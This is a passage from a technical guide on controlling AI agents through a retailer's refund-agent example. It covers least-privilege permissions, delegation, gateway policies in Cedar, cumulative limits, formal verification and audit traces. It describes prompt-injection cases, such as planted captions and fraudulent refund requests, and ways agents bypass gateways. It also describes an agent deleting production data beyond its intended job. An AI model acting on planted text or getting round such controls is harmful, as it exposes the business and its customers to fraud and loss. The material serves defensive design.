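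KBY Technologies describes per-agent identities as a preview and found no price, no date for general availability and no explanation of how they work. Customers therefore can't yet tell whether the new identities will replace the broad roles that many agents use today or be attached to those roles. If they are attached, the log would identify the refund agent, but the agent could still refund every order in the database. Giving sub-agents their own identities is promising because it could make a chain of agents much easier to trace, but a company designing an agent now should use the documented features of AgentCore Identity rather than wait.

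### What MCP requires

Because authorization in MCP is optional, a server can comply with the standard and still accept requests from anyone who can reach it. If a server does use authorization over the web, MCP requires OAuth 2.1 (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). Since June 2025, the specification has also required such a server to accept only tokens meant for it and not to forward them to other services. A server on a developer's own machine generally takes its credentials from the local settings instead, which is how coding assistants end up with administrator credentials.

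The rule against forwarding matters because anyone who receives a token that works everywhere can use it everywhere. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS article, warns that forwarding a user's token unchanged makes every tool that receives it a confused deputy. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise advises companies that use MCP to exchange the user's token at each step for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent.

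MCP can't limit an agent that bypasses it. AWS points out that a coding assistant with command-line access can call AWS services directly. The MCP servers that AWS runs add a mark that callers can't forge to each request they pass on. A customer can therefore write a rule that lets an employee delete files but blocks an agent from doing so through one of these servers. If the agent deletes the files from the command line, the mark is missing and the rule has no effect, so the underlying role still needs narrow permissions.

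### Calculating what an agent may do

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* sets out limits at several levels. The data service enforces the user's permissions. The agent's role has a cap on its permissions that holds even if somebody later loosens the role's other policies. Each task gets temporary credentials with a "session policy", which can narrow the role's permissions for that task but not add to them.

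An agent may perform an action only if all the limits allow it. Let $U$ be the user's permissions, $A$ the agent's ceiling and $T$ the scope of the present task. The agent's effective permissions are

$$P = U \cap A \cap T.$$

Suppose the customer with the broken headphones has two orders, number 101 for the headphones and number 102 for a kettle. Her neighbour has order 203. The retailer lets her see her own orders, get refunds on them and change her address:

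$$U = \{\text{read }101,\ \text{read }102,\ \text{refund }101,\ \text{refund }102,\ \text{change address}\}.$$

The refund agent can handle anyone's order but can't edit accounts:

$$A = \{\text{read }101,\ \text{read }102,\ \text{read }203,\ \text{refund }101,\ \text{refund }102,\ \text{refund }203\}.$$

She opened the conversation from the page for her headphones, so the software sets the task's scope to that order:

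$$T = \{\text{read }101,\ \text{refund }101\}.$$

Only reading and refunding order 101 are in all three sets. The customer's permissions exclude the neighbour's order, the agent's ceiling excludes the change of address, and the task's scope excludes the kettle. A fraudster who plants text in this conversation can't use it to refund the kettle, even though the customer and the agent could both refund it in another conversation.

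The model must not choose $T$, because planted text could cause it to request the widest possible scope, which would reduce the formula to $U \cap A$. Ordinary software should set the scope from something the model can't change, such as the page the customer came from. This is easy for a refund but hard for an open-ended request such as "sort out my account", where the retailer may have to start with read-only access and ask the customer to confirm anything more.

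The formula also fits employees better than customers. An employee already has accounts and permissions in the company's systems, but a customer can't operate the retailer's payment system, so the retailer has to define $U$ for her as a list of actions she is allowed to request. Sometimes the agent also needs a fact that the customer isn't allowed to see, such as whether her account is under fraud review. Giving the agent access to the fraud file would break the rule that it has no more access than she does. It is better for the refund service to check the file under its own identity and return only an approval or a refusal.

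For an agent with no user, $U$ drops out and only $A \cap T$ remains. Limiting its access then depends much more on the ceiling, so a nightly reporting agent should have a narrower role than an agent also limited by a user's permissions.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Now suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to compare the customer's photo of the headphones with the order. The second agent should get only what the first one has, reduced by its own ceiling and its own task. If $P_n$ is what the agent at step $n$ may do, then

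$$P_{n+1} = P_n \cap A_{n+1} \cap T_{n+1}, \quad \text{so} \quad P_{n+1} \subseteq P_n.$$

This is attenuation: authority can shrink at each step but never grow. Suppose the photo-checking agent normally handles complaints as well, so its ceiling includes reading any order and issuing gift cards. The photo contains a planted caption, and the refund agent is deceived into asking for a gift card too:

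$$P_1 = \{\text{read }101,\ \text{refund }101\}, \quad T_2 = \{\text{read }101,\ \text{issue gift card}\}.$$

The second agent gets permission only to read order 101. It can't issue the gift card, even though its own ceiling and the request both allow it, because the refund agent never had that permission to pass on.

If the refund agent copies its token to the photo-checking agent instead, the second agent can also refund order 101. The planted caption could then cause a payment through an agent that only needed to look at a picture, and the payment log will show the refund agent. The damage is worse if the second agent ignores the delegation and uses its own broad account, because it then has more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

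Uber has built a system that narrows authority in this way, according to Oleria. When an engineer's on-call agent asks an investigation agent for help, and that agent calls a tool through a gateway, a new token exchange at each step reduces the scope and records who is acting for whom. Oleria reports no measurements of how well the system works, but the system is evidence that a large company finds the approach practical.

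Delegation can branch and merge instead of forming a simple chain, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. For example, a shared research agent might work for two managers at once. If the software combines their permissions, each manager can learn information that only the other is allowed to see. The agent has to run the two tasks with separate credentials and contexts.

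Attenuation also doesn't limit how often agents use a permission. If the refund agent gives "refund 101" to two sub-agents, each acts within its authority, and the customer may receive $160 for $80 headphones. The duplicated purchase in Zhou and Zhang's example has the same cause. Surapani and colleagues call the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. For refunds, at least, the retailer can have the payment system refuse a second refund on the same order, because that system receives every agent's requests.

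### Why revocation is hard

Revoking authority is harder than granting it because many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If an employee loses access at 10:00 and her agent has a token that lasts until 10:45, the agent may be able to keep reading her files for 45 minutes. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, which limits this period but doesn't eliminate it.

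A chain of agents can keep using a user's authority after the user's token expires. Suppose every exchange produces a new 60-minute token. An employee's token, issued at 9:00, expires at 10:00. Her agent exchanges it at 9:59 for one that expires at 10:59, and a sub-agent exchanges that at 10:58 for one that expires at 11:58. The authority of a one-hour token has now lasted almost three hours. Applying attenuation to expiry times as well prevents this, because a new token then never expires later than the one it came from.

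Stored tokens may let an agent keep its access after the user signs out of the company's application. AgentCore Identity has a vault that stores tokens for outside services separately for each agent and user. In the example in AWS's security blog, a user lets an agent manage her Google calendar. The agent can then fetch the Google token from the vault without asking her again, and when that token expires, a stored "refresh token" can be used to get another. To end the agent's access, the company has to delete the stored tokens and cancel the consent at Google too. Even then, a sub-agent that already has a copy of the current token may still be able to use it.

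Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre, propose instead a system that keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom and checks it for each request. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or being valid only on secure hardware. If an employee withdraws her delegation, the next request that depends on it fails, however many agents are in between. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth tokens are poorly suited to chains of delegation because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued.

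A live check makes every request depend on the authorization service. If that service fails, the company must either stop its agents or let them act unchecked. Outside services such as Google also won't check requests against the retailer's graph. A reasonable compromise would be to use short-lived tokens for reading and a live check before payments or deletions. Neither design can recall an email that an agent has already sent.

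### Harm within correct permissions

An agent with exactly the right permissions can still use them badly, which is the most serious objection to this approach. The refund agent in the example can do only two things, but since one of them is issuing refunds, it can still refund headphones that were never broken. An employee's assistant has more room for error, because her permissions were granted on the assumption that a person would judge how to use them. AWS gives the example of an agent that is supposed to delete temporary files and mistakes production data for them. Its permissions allow the deletion, and an agent can make thousands of such calls in seconds.

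AWS recommends assuming that an agent could use every permission it has. A company should ask what would happen if the agent acted outside its intended purpose, as well as what the agent needs for its work. For example, an agent that reports on storage costs should be able to read files but not delete them. This is good advice, but it can't help when the dangerous action is part of the agent's job, such as issuing refunds.

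Surapani and colleagues argue that a valid token doesn't establish that a particular action is authorized. They want the software to check, at every tool call, what authority a person delegated and where the content that prompted the action came from. If a fraudster uses the "reason for return" box to request a refund to a different card, the software should therefore refuse, even though the agent has permission to issue refunds.

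The second question is hard to answer for the same reason that a model's output is hard to label, and a customer-service agent reads outside text in every conversation. The proposal works better for specific values, such as a card number that must come from the order record, than for the decision whether to issue a refund. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let somebody contest it afterwards.

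As the objection shows, identity is insufficient, but it still matters. Correct permissions limit a fraudster to one refund on one order instead of exposing every order in the database, and the retailer can probably afford to lose $80. The check on each call has to limit the remaining risk by restricting amounts and frequency.

### The minimum default for identity

A platform should create a separate identity for every agent when a developer deploys it, and should refuse to run any agent that has no named owner. AWS says its AgentCore hosting service already creates an identity for each agent automatically. A new identity should have no access to business data until somebody grants it, and should not be able to take on a human's role.

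Every data service should require an agent that serves users to present the current user's identity, and should reject the request if that identity is missing. AWS's maturity scale puts this control at level 4, "Proactive", and central management of agent identities at level 3. That order is a poor guide for an agent that reads customers' records, though it may reflect how companies usually adopt the controls. Such an agent shouldn't go into production until the data service can distinguish one customer from another.

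Credentials should expire within an hour, or within 15 minutes for payments. When one agent delegates to another, the platform should exchange the token for one that has narrower permissions and expires no later than the original. It should reject a forwarded copy of the original. One switch should stop an agent on every system the company controls, and staff should have a list of the outside services where they still have to cancel its access by hand.

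## Checking each action before it runs

Permissions determine which orders the refund agent can touch, but not how much it can refund or how often. A company can limit the amount and frequency of refunds at a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks every call against policy. On AWS, AgentCore Gateway carries the calls, and Policy in AgentCore determines which ones are allowed. Amazon announced the policy feature in December 2025 and describes it as deterministic controls that operate outside the agent's code.

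### One refund call through the gateway

Suppose the customer with the broken headphones has asked for her $80 back, and the agent has already looked up the order. The refund then takes four steps:

1. **The request.** The model asks for the refund tool and supplies the order number, the amount and the card as arguments. The agent's program sends this to the gateway with an access token.
2. **The facts.** The gateway verifies the token and passes a description of the call to the policy engine, which is ordinary software that compares requests with rules. The description covers who is calling, which tool they want, which gateway they are using and what arguments they have supplied.
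3. **The decision.** The engine allows the call if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Otherwise it denies the call.
4. **The result.** If the engine allows the call, the gateway passes it to the refund service and returns the answer to the agent. If not, the gateway returns an error, and the refund service never receives the call.

If the customer's headphones cost $140, the error goes into the model's context like any other tool result, and the model picks its next step. AWS's David Richardson told VentureBeat that the aim is to make the agent reconsider, so the wording of the error matters. A bare "denied" may lead the model to try again or to tell the customer that the system is down. "Over the $100 limit" may prompt it to request two refunds of $70 instead. An error that directs the agent to its staff hand-off tool is better, though the retailer can't rely on the model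 to use it.

The engine can trust some of the facts in step 2 more than others. The caller's identity comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model writes the arguments. That is harmless when an argument determines what happens, because if the model writes $80 to get past the limit, the refund service pays only $80. An argument that only describes the world, such as "manager_approved", is dangerous because a fraudster's text could persuade the model to fill it in falsely. The gateway or the refund service should get such facts from the system where managers record their approvals.

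### The $100 rule in Cedar

Cedar, the language for AgentCore policies, is open source. AWS argues that controls like these work at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and says it designed Cedar so that people can read the rules and software can analyse them. With a shortened name for the gateway, the refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
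  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
  principal.getTag("client_id") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

- `permit` makes this a rule that allows something. The other kind of rule begins with `forbid`.
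- The `principal` line restricts the rule to callers with an OAuth token that the gateway has verified.
- The `action` line names one tool. The rule doesn't cover gift cards or changes of address, so the agent needs other rules for those.
- The `resource` line restricts the rule to the retailer's own gateway.
- `when` introduces the conditions. The symbol `&&` means "and", so every condition has to be true.
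- The two `client_id` lines use the agent's identity as an input. The first checks that the token has this field, and the second checks that it names the refund agent.
- The `currency` line is there because 10,000 cents is a limit only if the payment is in dollars.
- The last two lines require an amount above zero and no higher than $100. Without the first of them, a negative amount would pass, and some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge.

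The engine denies a $140 refund because no `permit` matches it, so the rule doesn't need to mention refunds above $100. Cedar only returns a decision to allow or deny, so the retailer has to separately build the step that hands the customer to a member of staff.

Cedar ignores any rule that it can't evaluate, such as one that refers to a missing field. This is safe for a `permit`, since the call loses its permission, but not for a `forbid`. For example, the retailer might allow all refunds and then forbid those with `amount_cents` above 10,000. If a new version of the tool renames that field, the `forbid` silently stops working and refunds of any size are allowed. Checking the rules against the tool's current list of fields catches this mistake, but a `permit` that covers only refunds with `amount_cents` up to 10,000 avoids the problem altogether.

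A developer can change what a tool's field means without renaming it. If `amount_cents` is changed to hold whole dollars, the rule above allows a refund of $10,000. Wei and Xiong argue that a policy should depend on an "effect contract", a description of what a call actually does, and that the company should recheck the contract whenever the tool's version changes.

### Twelve refunds of $90

The Cedar rule checks one call at a time. Suppose a fraudster has bought twelve items and asks the agent for a $90 refund on each. Every call is within the limit, so the engine allows all twelve and the retailer pays out $1,080.

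A cumulative limit closes this gap. Let $S$ be the amount that the customer has already received today and $a$ the amount of the new refund. With a daily limit of $300, the service allows the refund only if

$$S + a \le 300.$$

The first three refunds bring the total to $90, $180 and $270. The fourth would bring it to $360, so the service refuses it, and the retailer has lost $270. An honest customer who returns four such items in a day will also have to wait for a staff member, which seems an acceptable drawback.

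The number $S$ isn't in the call, and Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so another service has to do the counting. The refund service is the best place for this because it also handles refunds that employees issue and any that bypass the gateway.

Keeping a running total is harder when calls arrive at the same time. If the total is $180 and two requests for $90 arrive together, the service may read $180 for each, calculate $270 and approve both, which brings the total to $360 and over the limit. Wei and Xiong propose an atomic reservation, in which the service checks the limit and sets the money aside in one indivisible step before it makes the payment. Once the service has reserved $90 for the first request, the total is $270, so it refuses the second.

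If the payment fails, the service releases the reservation. If the connection drops before a response arrives, the customer may or may not have been paid, so the service should keep the reservation until the outcome is confirmed. Any retry should carry the same identifier so that the payment system can detect a duplicate. Wei and Xiong prove that reservations preserve a shared limit if the step is indivisible, but they have not measured a deployed system.

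The retailer also has to decide what to count. A limit per customer doesn't stop a fraudster with twelve accounts, and $300 a day is still $9,000 over thirty days. A daily limit on everything the agent pays out would catch fraud spread across accounts, but it could also cut off honest customers after a bad batch of headphones. It therefore makes sense to combine a firm daily limit per customer, a monthly limit per customer, and an overall limit that alerts staff well before it blocks anybody.

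### What AWS Greenlight adds

A retailer with one refund rule can check it by reading it. A mortgage lender has thousands of rules from government agencies, investors and banks, and nobody can see by reading them whether two of them conflict. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, is for rulebooks of this kind. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

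1. The company chooses the material that describes its rules, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls.
2. A large language model drafts policies from this material.
3. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, flags conflicts and finds paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach.
4. Staff see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and then accept or reject it.
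5. Greenlight deploys the approved policies to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, which enforce them outside the agent.

Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations until the company allows them. It can later propose new rules based on records of the agent's activity, for staff to approve. Support for multi-agent systems is planned but not yet available.

The third step is the new part. Suppose the retailer wants to be sure that no request $r$ can ever produce a refund above $100:

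$$\forall r:\ \text{allowed}(r) \Rightarrow \text{amount}(r) \le 100.$$

A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, which here is a request above $100 that the rules allow. Suppose the loyalty team adds a rule giving gold members a full refund on any faulty item. The solver finds that a gold member could get a $250 refund on a faulty speaker, even though both rules look sensible on their own. Fifty test refunds for ordinary customers would not have revealed this. If the retailer adds a `forbid` rule for refunds above $100, the solver finds no counterexample, so the statement holds for every request that the rules can describe.

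Frank Dickson of Dickson Research, in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that AgentCore Policy already enforces rules outside the agent. In Dickson's view, Greenlight adds three things: its solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools, its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and it finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can change the card on an account and also issue refunds to that card could send money to a fraudster without breaking the rule for either action.

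### Enforcement is not the same as success

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, makes the case for Greenlight with a calculation, which Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. If an agent has a 0.1% error rate and runs through 1,000 loops, it has about a 35% chance of success. The exact figure is slightly higher:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368.$$

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Neither assumption quite holds for real agents, which often detect and correct failed calls, but small error rates still add up over long tasks.

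Greenlight doesn't remove most of those errors, though. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, as saying that it gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". The 100 percent applies to forbidden calls. Blocking a wrong refund prevents a loss, but the customer still doesn't have the right refund. If the agent misreads an order and pays $60 instead of $80, no limit will stop it.

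An example from Shawn Bice, AWS's vice-president of AI services, has the same difficulty. According to Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, an airline makes 100,000 rebookings every day, and mistakes in 1% of them could leave 1,000 people without a flight. Greenlight proposed a rule against leaving any passenger stranded, and proved that it holds. A gateway can stop an agent from cancelling an old booking before it has confirmed a new one. But it can't create a seat on a full flight, and a weather cancellation strands a passenger even if the agent does nothing forbidden. The proof must therefore be about a narrower statement concerning the agent's calls, and the airline needs to know exactly what that statement is.

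### Four things a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from the rules and some assumptions about the world. As Dickson summarizes it, "Math can prove the rulebook is consistent with itself", but it can't prove that the rulebook is right. Four kinds of error can remain despite a proof.

Greenlight uses a language model to draft formal rules from a company's ordinary documents, and those rules can misstate what the documents say. AWS has published detailed advice on this problem in an older, separate product, Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails, which tests a model's written answers against a policy. That product also drafts its rules with a language model, so similar mistakes are likely in Greenlight.

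AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of text that is too vague to translate well. Even clear text can produce two variables for the same thing, such as months of tenure and months of service, and a rule may then test one while the software fills in the other. Another common error is a bare assertion, a statement without conditions. If "our customers are eligible for refunds" becomes a fact that is always true, it contradicts every rule that makes a customer ineligible.

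AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* adds that this figure applies when the translation from ordinary language to logic is unambiguous. It therefore doesn't cover the harder, ambiguous cases, such as when the software may read "5%" as either 5 or 0.05.

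Tool calls avoid part of this problem. A guardrail on written answers has to translate each new answer, but a refund call already has a number in a named field, so the gateway doesn't have to interpret prose. The rules themselves can still contain drafting mistakes.

**A missing rule can let a wrong answer pass.** In AWS's own example, an assistant tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The software translates the answer correctly and finds it valid because the only relevant rule grants leave after six months. Nobody has written the rule that excludes part-time staff, and a solver cannot infer it from the other rules.

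Denial by default makes some omissions safe, such as the forgotten rule for gift cards. But if the retailer forgets to exclude final-sale items from a refund rule, the agent refunds them and nobody complains. Staff should look hardest for such missing exceptions.

**False inputs.** According to Dickson, AWS's documentation says Greenlight's analysis assumes tools report their actions accurately. If an identity check returns "verified" for the wrong person, a payment can satisfy every rule that depends on the check and still go to a stranger. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless the rule or the call includes it. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" may not block payments to "ACME Limited". Identifiers such as supplier numbers are safer than names.

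**Calls that avoid the gateway.** AWS says enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. Greenlight's permission check examines the gateway and agent environment that the customer specifies, but Dickson notes that it does not check whether the agent can reach a different one. An agent that holds a password to the payment system can therefore get around a proven rule by calling that system directly.

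### Does a proven rule need testing only once?

A proof covers all the scenarios in the model together, so nobody has to generalise from one. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that companies "will only have to test each rule once", because a policy that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any other. That explanation is wrong as it stands, because a rule that works in one scenario may fail in the next, as the example of the gold member's speaker shows.

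Once the solver has shown that a fixed set of rules never allows a refund above $100, running another thousand refunds through the same rules adds nothing. But the proof applies only to that exact set. When the loyalty team adds its rule, the proof no longer holds, even though the original rule hasn't changed. The solver has to run again after every change to the rules or the tools, which takes little effort if the platform does it automatically.

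Tests can also check whether the rules match what people meant, which a proof can't do. AWS's procedure for improving its Automated Reasoning policies depends on tests. The automatic repair of rules requires at least one test, staff approve each change after seeing its effect on the saved tests, and AWS advises testing again afterwards. AWS also supplies a "fidelity report" that scores how much of the source document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

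*Prove it part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) claims that a team can go from a compliance document to verification in production in 30 minutes. This AWS estimate also looks optimistic. The software may run in that time, but a refunds manager needs longer to read forty extracted rules and remember the exception for final-sale items.

The retailer should therefore keep a small set of real cases with known answers and send them through the live gateway after every change: an $80 refund that must pass, a $140 refund that must fail, a fourth refund of $90 and a gold member's speaker. If somebody has detached the policy from the gateway, the $140 refund will succeed and expose a problem that a proof about the rules can't detect.

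### What benchmarks have measured

The best-known academic test of this approach is probably Progent, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025. Developers write rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo, ASB and AgentPoison, while the agents remained about as useful and as fast as before. They also found that language models can write effective rules automatically.

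The 0% rate is impressive, but it depends on the attacks in the benchmark. Planted instructions in such tests usually ask for something the user's task doesn't require, such as a payment to a stranger, and a narrow rule blocks that easily. The rule wouldn't stop a fraudster who asks for an $80 refund on working headphones, because it permits the refund call. PCAS greatly improved compliance with company policies but still left some violations, which may be closer to what a business with complicated rules should expect.

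The rule itself should add almost no delay, because comparing two numbers takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a call to a large model often takes several seconds. The trip to the gateway, a lookup of the customer's daily total and any second model in the path will add more. Waiting for human approval can add hours.

There is still little evidence from live use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) tested one newer design only in simulated trading. Most of the Greenlight customers that Pogorelec names are planning to use it or building it into their own products. Before relying on such a system, a retailer should test it on its own traffic and measure how many forbidden calls get through, how many legitimate refunds fail, and how much longer customers wait.

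### Human approval and its limits

Some decisions need judgment that no rule can supply, and a person should make them. But people are slow and get tired. Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech Research Group told CBINEWS that people who approve every action one by one eventually miss things. After hundreds of harmless requests, an approver starts to click "yes" without reading, which is called approval fatigue.

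Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking all of them would take about 67 hours, more than eight employees' working days, so the agent would save the retailer very little. If only the 5% above $100 need approval, checking takes a little over three hours. A good limit on automatic refunds therefore protects the retailer's money and helps maintain the quality of human review, because the approver sees requests that are worth reading.

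The approval screen should show the exact call the gateway is holding, including the order, the amount and the card. If it shows the agent's summary instead, a planted instruction that has misled the agent may mislead the approver too. The approval should cover only that call, so the agent can't change the card afterwards.

Approvals can also go out of date. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. Before it runs, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, but a program that treats the order as already approved will execute it anyway. Shajari proposes giving each state of the agent's authority a version number. If an order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint before the trade rejects it and requires a new decision. The retailer has the same problem if a manager approves a $140 refund on Friday, the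 fraud team freezes the account on Saturday and the payment goes out on Monday.

### Spending limits

AWS also announced Bedrock Gateway, to limit what customers spend on AI models. It is separate from the similarly named AgentCore Gateway, which checks tool calls. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, describes Bedrock Gateway as the financial control alongside Greenlight's rules, and warns that some of AWS's new products are less mature than others. KBY Technologies says AWS previewed the dollar limits, and Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that Garman presented them in the December 1 keynote.

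A limit on model spending helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop, such as requesting the same blocked refund thousands of times, but it doesn't limit the money the agent moves. The model calls behind a $5,000 refund may cost a few cents, so the retailer needs both this limit and the one in the refund service.

Stopping an agent as soon as it reaches its spending limit can leave a task half done. If the agent has cancelled an order for $80 headphones but not yet issued the refund, the customer has neither the headphones nor the money. The platform should warn staff before the agent reaches the limit, refuse new tasks once it does, and keep a small reserve to finish or reverse tasks already in progress.

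### Sandboxes and restricted networks

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach on its machine and network. According to Faye, Strands Box runs each agent in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own operating system. An agent that runs harmful code therefore damages only its own temporary machine.

For the refund agent, the network restriction matters more. The agent needs to reach only the model and the gateway. If the sandbox blocks every other destination, a leaked password to the payment system is of little use to the agent, because it can't connect to that system directly. The retailer can also have the payment system accept refund requests only from the gateway. With both restrictions in place, a single configuration mistake doesn't let the agent bypass the rules.

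A sandbox can also reduce the number of approvals. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of its coding agent, since the agent could work freely inside the sandbox and needed permission only to go outside it.

Restricting where an agent can connect is less effective when the agent needs the open web. An agent allowed to visit any website can send a customer's address outside the company by including it in a web request. Even a short list of allowed sites may include one where outsiders can read what the agent posts. These agents also need limits on what data they can hold.

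### The minimum default for actions

A platform should place every new production agent behind a gateway that denies all calls by default, without anyone having to attach a policy. The developer then allows tools one at a time. If the policy engine fails or can't get information required by a rule, the gateway should refuse the call. The agent's network should allow connections only to the model and the gateway.

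Any tool that moves money, deletes data or sends information outside the company should have two empty fields, one for a limit per call and one for a cumulative limit, and should not run until somebody has filled in both. The company has to choose the figures because the platform's developers can't know whether $100, for example, is the right limit for it. The service behind the tool should enforce the cumulative limit by atomically reserving each call's amount before the call runs. Calls above either limit should go to a named person, whose approval covers only that exact call and expires after a short time.

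Dickson advises companies to run new rules in log-only mode first, which records what the rules would have blocked but lets it through. This is good advice for a rule that tightens an existing limit, but it is dangerous for an agent's first refund rule, because the agent has no limit until that rule takes effect. A new agent should start with blocking on and a person approving every irreversible action. The company can then raise the limit on what the agent may do without approval, as the record of approvals shows that this is safe.

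## The audit record: reconstructing what an agent did

A gateway stops only the calls its rules forbid. When a harmful call gets through, the company has to work out what happened from whatever its systems recorded at the time.

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer on December 3 that she never received the $80 refund for her headphones. The payment system shows that the retailer paid it on November 24. Both statements may be true if the money went to somebody else.

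### From questions to fields

Surapani and colleagues list what a system should check for each tool call: whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which service, within what constraints and with what audit evidence. Someone investigating a dispute needs nearly the same information. The table lists it as fields, filled in for the disputed refund.

| Question | Fields | Values for the disputed refund |
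|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version acted? | Agent, release, model version, prompt version | refund-agent, release 3.2, model version of September 14, prompt 18 |
| For whom? | User, chain of delegation, scope of the task | Customer 5120, directly to refund-agent, order 101 only |
| On what information? | Source, time, trust label and saved copy of each item in the context | Customer's message (outside text); order 101, read at 14:02:08; returns policy 9 |
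| What did it request? | Tool, tool version, arguments | issue_refund, version 4; order 101, $80, card ending 4417 |
| Under which rule? | Rule, version of the rule set, decision, any approver | refund-limit, rule set 7, allowed, no approver |
| With what result? | The service's answer and reference number | Paid, refund RF-5531 |
| When, and at which step? | Time, trace ID, step number | November 24, 14:02:11, trace 7c1e, step 4 |

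Version numbers are easy to leave out. If the retailer rewrote the agent's prompt on November 28, an investigator who opens the current prompt will read instructions the agent didn't have when it acted. The record needs the version of the whole rule set as well as the name of one rule, because a gateway that denies by default may refuse a call that no rule mentions.

The saved copies matter for a similar reason. A pointer to order 101 leads to the current version of the order, which somebody may have changed since the model read it. According to Lagonsin, AWS Context links its results to their sources. It can therefore supply the pointer, but the retailer also needs the text the model received.

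AWS's *Security and governance*, a guide for companies that build AI systems on its cloud, recommends a shorter list of fields for each log entry: the prompt version, the input and output, the agent's tool calls, the ID of the IAM principal, the time and the trace ID. The list is a good start, but it omits the rule that allowed the call. It may not identify the customer either, because the IAM principal will often be the agent's own role. A retailer that logged only these fields could show that the refund agent had paid $80, but might not be able to show which customer the refund was for or why the gateway allowed it.

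The audit record should also include refused calls. A fraudster may try three wordings before one works, and the failed attempts are often the best evidence of what he was trying to do.

### Working through the disputed refund

With these fields, an investigator can start from the payment and work backwards:

1. **The payment.** Refund RF-5531 went to a card ending in 4417. The customer paid for the headphones with a card ending in 2290, so she is right that she never received the money.
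2. **The call.** The trace ID on the payment leads to the gateway's record. The refund agent supplied the card number as an argument, and rule set 7 allowed the call.
3. **The source of the card number.** The order record that the agent read contains 2290. The number 4417 appears in only one item in the context, the customer's message, which asks for the refund to go to "my new card".
4. **The rule.** Rule set 7 checks the agent's identity, the currency and the amount. It doesn't check the card, so the gateway applied it correctly.
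5. **The person.** The retailer's sign-in log shows that somebody reset the password for customer 5120 from an unfamiliar device twelve minutes before the conversation.

A fraudster had probably taken over her account, although the record can't establish who was at the keyboard. It does show that the refund tool allowed payment to a card other than the original. The retailer should pay her the $80 and remove the card argument from the tool, so that the refund service always pays the original card.

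The retailer can also use the fields to look for other victims. A search for refunds sent to a different card from the one on the order finds 44 more between November 24 and December 2. Finding them by reading conversations could take weeks.

The case also shows why Surapani and colleagues keep the delegation graph separate from the provenance graph, which records where each piece of content came from. The delegation looks normal because the customer's account asked for a refund on the customer's own order, so the problem is visible only in the provenance.

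An investigator can't replace the record by running the task again, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt and the provider may have withdrawn the September version. But the retailer can rerun the policy check and get the same decision if it has kept rule set 7 and the exact request. This is another advantage of keeping rules in ordinary code.

### How three sets of records become one trace

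No single system in this example has all the fields. The agent's program has the prompt and the model's reply, the gateway has the call and the rule, and the refund service has the payment. Matching their records by time doesn't work well because the clocks may differ by a second or two, and a company whose agents make 400,000 calls a day averages almost five calls a second.

The usual solution is a shared identifier. The program that receives the customer's message creates a random trace ID and attaches it to every request that follows. Each operation, such as a model call or a payment, also gets an ID of its own and saves the ID of the operation that started it. Engineers call the record of one operation a span. Software can rebuild the task as a tree from these IDs, even if the records arrive late or in the wrong order:

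```
invoke_agent   refund-agent
  chat           model requests the order
  execute_tool   look_up_order
  chat           model requests the refund
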